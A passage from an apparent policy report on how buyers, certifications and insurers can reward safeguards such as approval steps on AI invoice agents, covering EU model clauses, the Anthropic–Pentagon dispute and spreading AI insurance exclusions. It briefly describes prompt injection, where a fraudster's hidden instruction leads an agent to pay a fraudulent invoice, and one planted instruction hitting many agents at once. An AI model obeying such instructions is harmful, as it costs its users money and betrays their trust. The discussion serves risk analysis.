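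Public buyers in Europe can use more specific contract language. Model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support, include a version for high-risk systems that requires automatic event logs and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary, and each buyer still has to describe the measures it wants. A city could use them to require an approval step in an invoice agent, even though the AI Act probably would not require one.

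Large companies often ask suppliers for certificates. Microsoft, for instance, asks some of its AI suppliers for certification to ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor would look at the supplier's policies, risk assessments and assigned responsibilities. The audit may lead the supplier to add safeguards, but the certificate alone does not show that a particular agent stops when told to.

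### When a buyer wants fewer limits

A powerful customer can also push a supplier to remove restrictions. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have reached different conclusions because the government relied on two different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2 to 1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the ruling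 still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Military commanders have good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or restrict a system during an operation. But a supplier needs some of that influence to repair a weak defence against prompt injection or disable a dangerous feature. After this ruling, a company that wants military contracts may keep less control over its products or ask for fewer limits.

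The Anthropic case shows how much a supplier can lose by insisting on terms that a large customer dislikes. It does not show that the Pentagon opposes technical safeguards such as sandboxes or payment caps, because the limits Anthropic wanted were promises about how a customer would use its model.

In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their report. American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warn that removing them later would take years.

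A rule based on a model's country of origin could quickly change which models federal contractors use, since few would give up federal work to keep a cheaper model. But it would do little to spread safeguards for agents. A contractor could comply by replacing a sandboxed Chinese model with an American one that has full access to the contractor's files.

### How an insurer can reward an approval step

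An insurer can encourage a safeguard by charging customers less if they have it, by making it a condition of cover, or by excluding losses that occur without it. Many cyber insurers already make cover conditional on multi-factor authentication, which requires users to confirm a login with something besides a password. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on an electronics firm, Travelers went to court to cancel the firm's policy because the firm had wrongly stated that it used this protection on its servers. The firm agreed to give up the policy.

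The wholesaler's agent can show how a lower price would work, using invented numbers. Suppose 12 fraudulent invoices arrive each year, the agent obeys one in 50, and each payment costs $20,000. An approval step catches 60 percent of the payments that would otherwise go through. The insurer covers the whole loss and sets premiums so that 75 cents of every dollar goes on claims:

| Yearly figures, all invented | No approval step | Approval step |
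|---|---|---|
| Expected number of frauds paid | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| Expected loss | $4,800 | $1,920 |
| Premium | $6,400 | $2,560 |
| Clerk's time | $0 | $1,200 |
| Premium and clerk's time | $6,400 | $3,760 |

The approval step saves the wholesaler $2,640 a year. This discount gives the wholesaler a reason to adopt the step before anything goes wrong, whereas a claim-free discount like Washington's would mostly reward it for being lucky.

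However, insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't tell which customers have an approval step. Suppose half of them do, and the insurer charges everyone the average premium of $4,480. The wholesaler would pay the same premium with or without approvals, so it could save $1,200 in clerk's time by turning them off. Without insurance it would have kept them, because they prevent $2,880 of expected losses. A deductible that makes the customer pay the first $5,000 of each loss would help a little. Keeping approvals on would then save the wholesaler $720 in expected losses, which is still less than the $1,200 they cost.

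The insurer therefore needs cheap evidence. Inspecting the wholesaler for $3,000 a year would use up the whole benefit. But a laboratory could test the product once for $60,000, or $30 each for 2,000 insured customers, and the product could send the insurer a monthly record of whether approvals were still turned on. The insurer would also have to check that the clerk was reading the approval requests.

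### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

Many insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI rather than reflecting safeguards in premiums. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes a general liability policy's cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for that last category, and a third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

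If the wholesaler's agent emailed customers a false accusation against a supplier, either of the first two exclusions could leave the wholesaler without cover for the supplier's defamation claim. General liability insurance does not normally cover money a firm loses itself, so the wholesaler would need crime or cyber insurance to cover its $20,000 payment to a fraudster.

Insurers were increasingly filing the exclusions with state regulators in the summer, but Joe Lam, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would either hold back, because customers might reject such a policy, or cover the risk for a higher premium.

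In 2025 Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and people who manage benefit plans. It excludes claims arising from the use or development of AI, or from a customer's internal rules and procedures for AI. A firm sued for running an agent without an approval step would have difficulty claiming under such a policy, and so would a firm that had the step but whose clerk missed a fraud.

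An exclusion should give a business a strong reason to be careful, because the business will bear the whole loss, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Kenneally's company plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it benefits if people think current cover is poor.

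Cyber insurers have been less hostile. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, the broker Marsh said insurers were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it still covered conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. Both companies sell cyber cover, so they have an interest in reassuring customers, but their statements are compatible with reports of AI exclusions, which mostly concern other types of policy.

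The wholesaler could still have trouble making a cyber claim. Many policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, but the wholesaler had deliberately given its agent the access it used. The fraudster's hidden instruction might count as an attack. If the agent had misread an invoice instead, there would be no attacker, and some insurers may classify a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

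A few companies sell cover specifically for AI, and Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL, which cover risks such as poor performance, false output and infringement of intellectual property. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions, and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor raised $10 million in October. Its plan would solve the problem of evidence, because the insurer would run the safeguard. But Harbor would also have a reason to block too little, to avoid annoying customers, and a reason to block too much, to avoid claims. It is too early to know which incentive would be stronger.

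### Too few claims and too many shared models

Insurers know much less about agents than about saws. Suppose an insurer covers 500 firms with approval steps and 500 without, and the approval step halves the yearly chance of a claim from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Each year, the insurer would expect about five claims from the firms without the step and two or three from the firms with it, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance. To tell whether the step reduces claims, the insurer would need many more customers or many more years of data, and the agents would have changed by then.

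Lawsuits are little help to insurers trying to work out how often an agent pays the wrong account. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study that found 137 percent more AI-related suits in 2025 than in 2024, but McMullin said that most AI litigation so far had concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors. Insurers could learn more by pooling claims with competitors and recording which safeguards were on when each loss occurred.

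When many firms use the same model, one flaw can cause losses at all of them at once, a problem that even perfect data on ordinary losses would not solve. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $20,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay between 80 and 120 claims a year, or about $2 million. Now suppose that all the firms use the same model, and once in a hundred years a flaw in it hits all of them. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $200 million.

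Insurers covering agents have to worry about a single planted instruction that works on thousands of customers' agents at once. Saws rarely pose this risk, because one saw's kickback does not make another kick back. An executive at the data firm Verisk told Reuters that discussions about targeted exclusions had focused partly on such events. An insurer could also cap its total payout for any one model, or charge more when too many customers depend on it. But neither measure helps a small firm whose software supplier chose the model and may not disclose which one.

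### People outside these markets

Someone using a browser agent at home has no procurement department and may have no insurance that covers the agent's mistakes. People harmed by other people's agents have even less influence over safeguards. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no contract with Anthropic in which they could have required an approval step. Liability insurance protects third parties only to the extent that the law makes someone pay for the harm, and insurers have little reason to demand safeguards against harm that rarely leads to a claim.

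Small businesses have more options because they can buy together. PACE's members include districts too small to bargain with a saw company or employ their own safety inspectors, and the smallest receive the largest share of a saw's price. A trade association of wholesalers could similarly test a few invoice agents and negotiate one contract, with an approval step and a payment cap, that its members could join. If 400 wholesalers each paid $6,000 a year, the contract would be worth $2.4 million a year, twelve times as much as the hospital group's.
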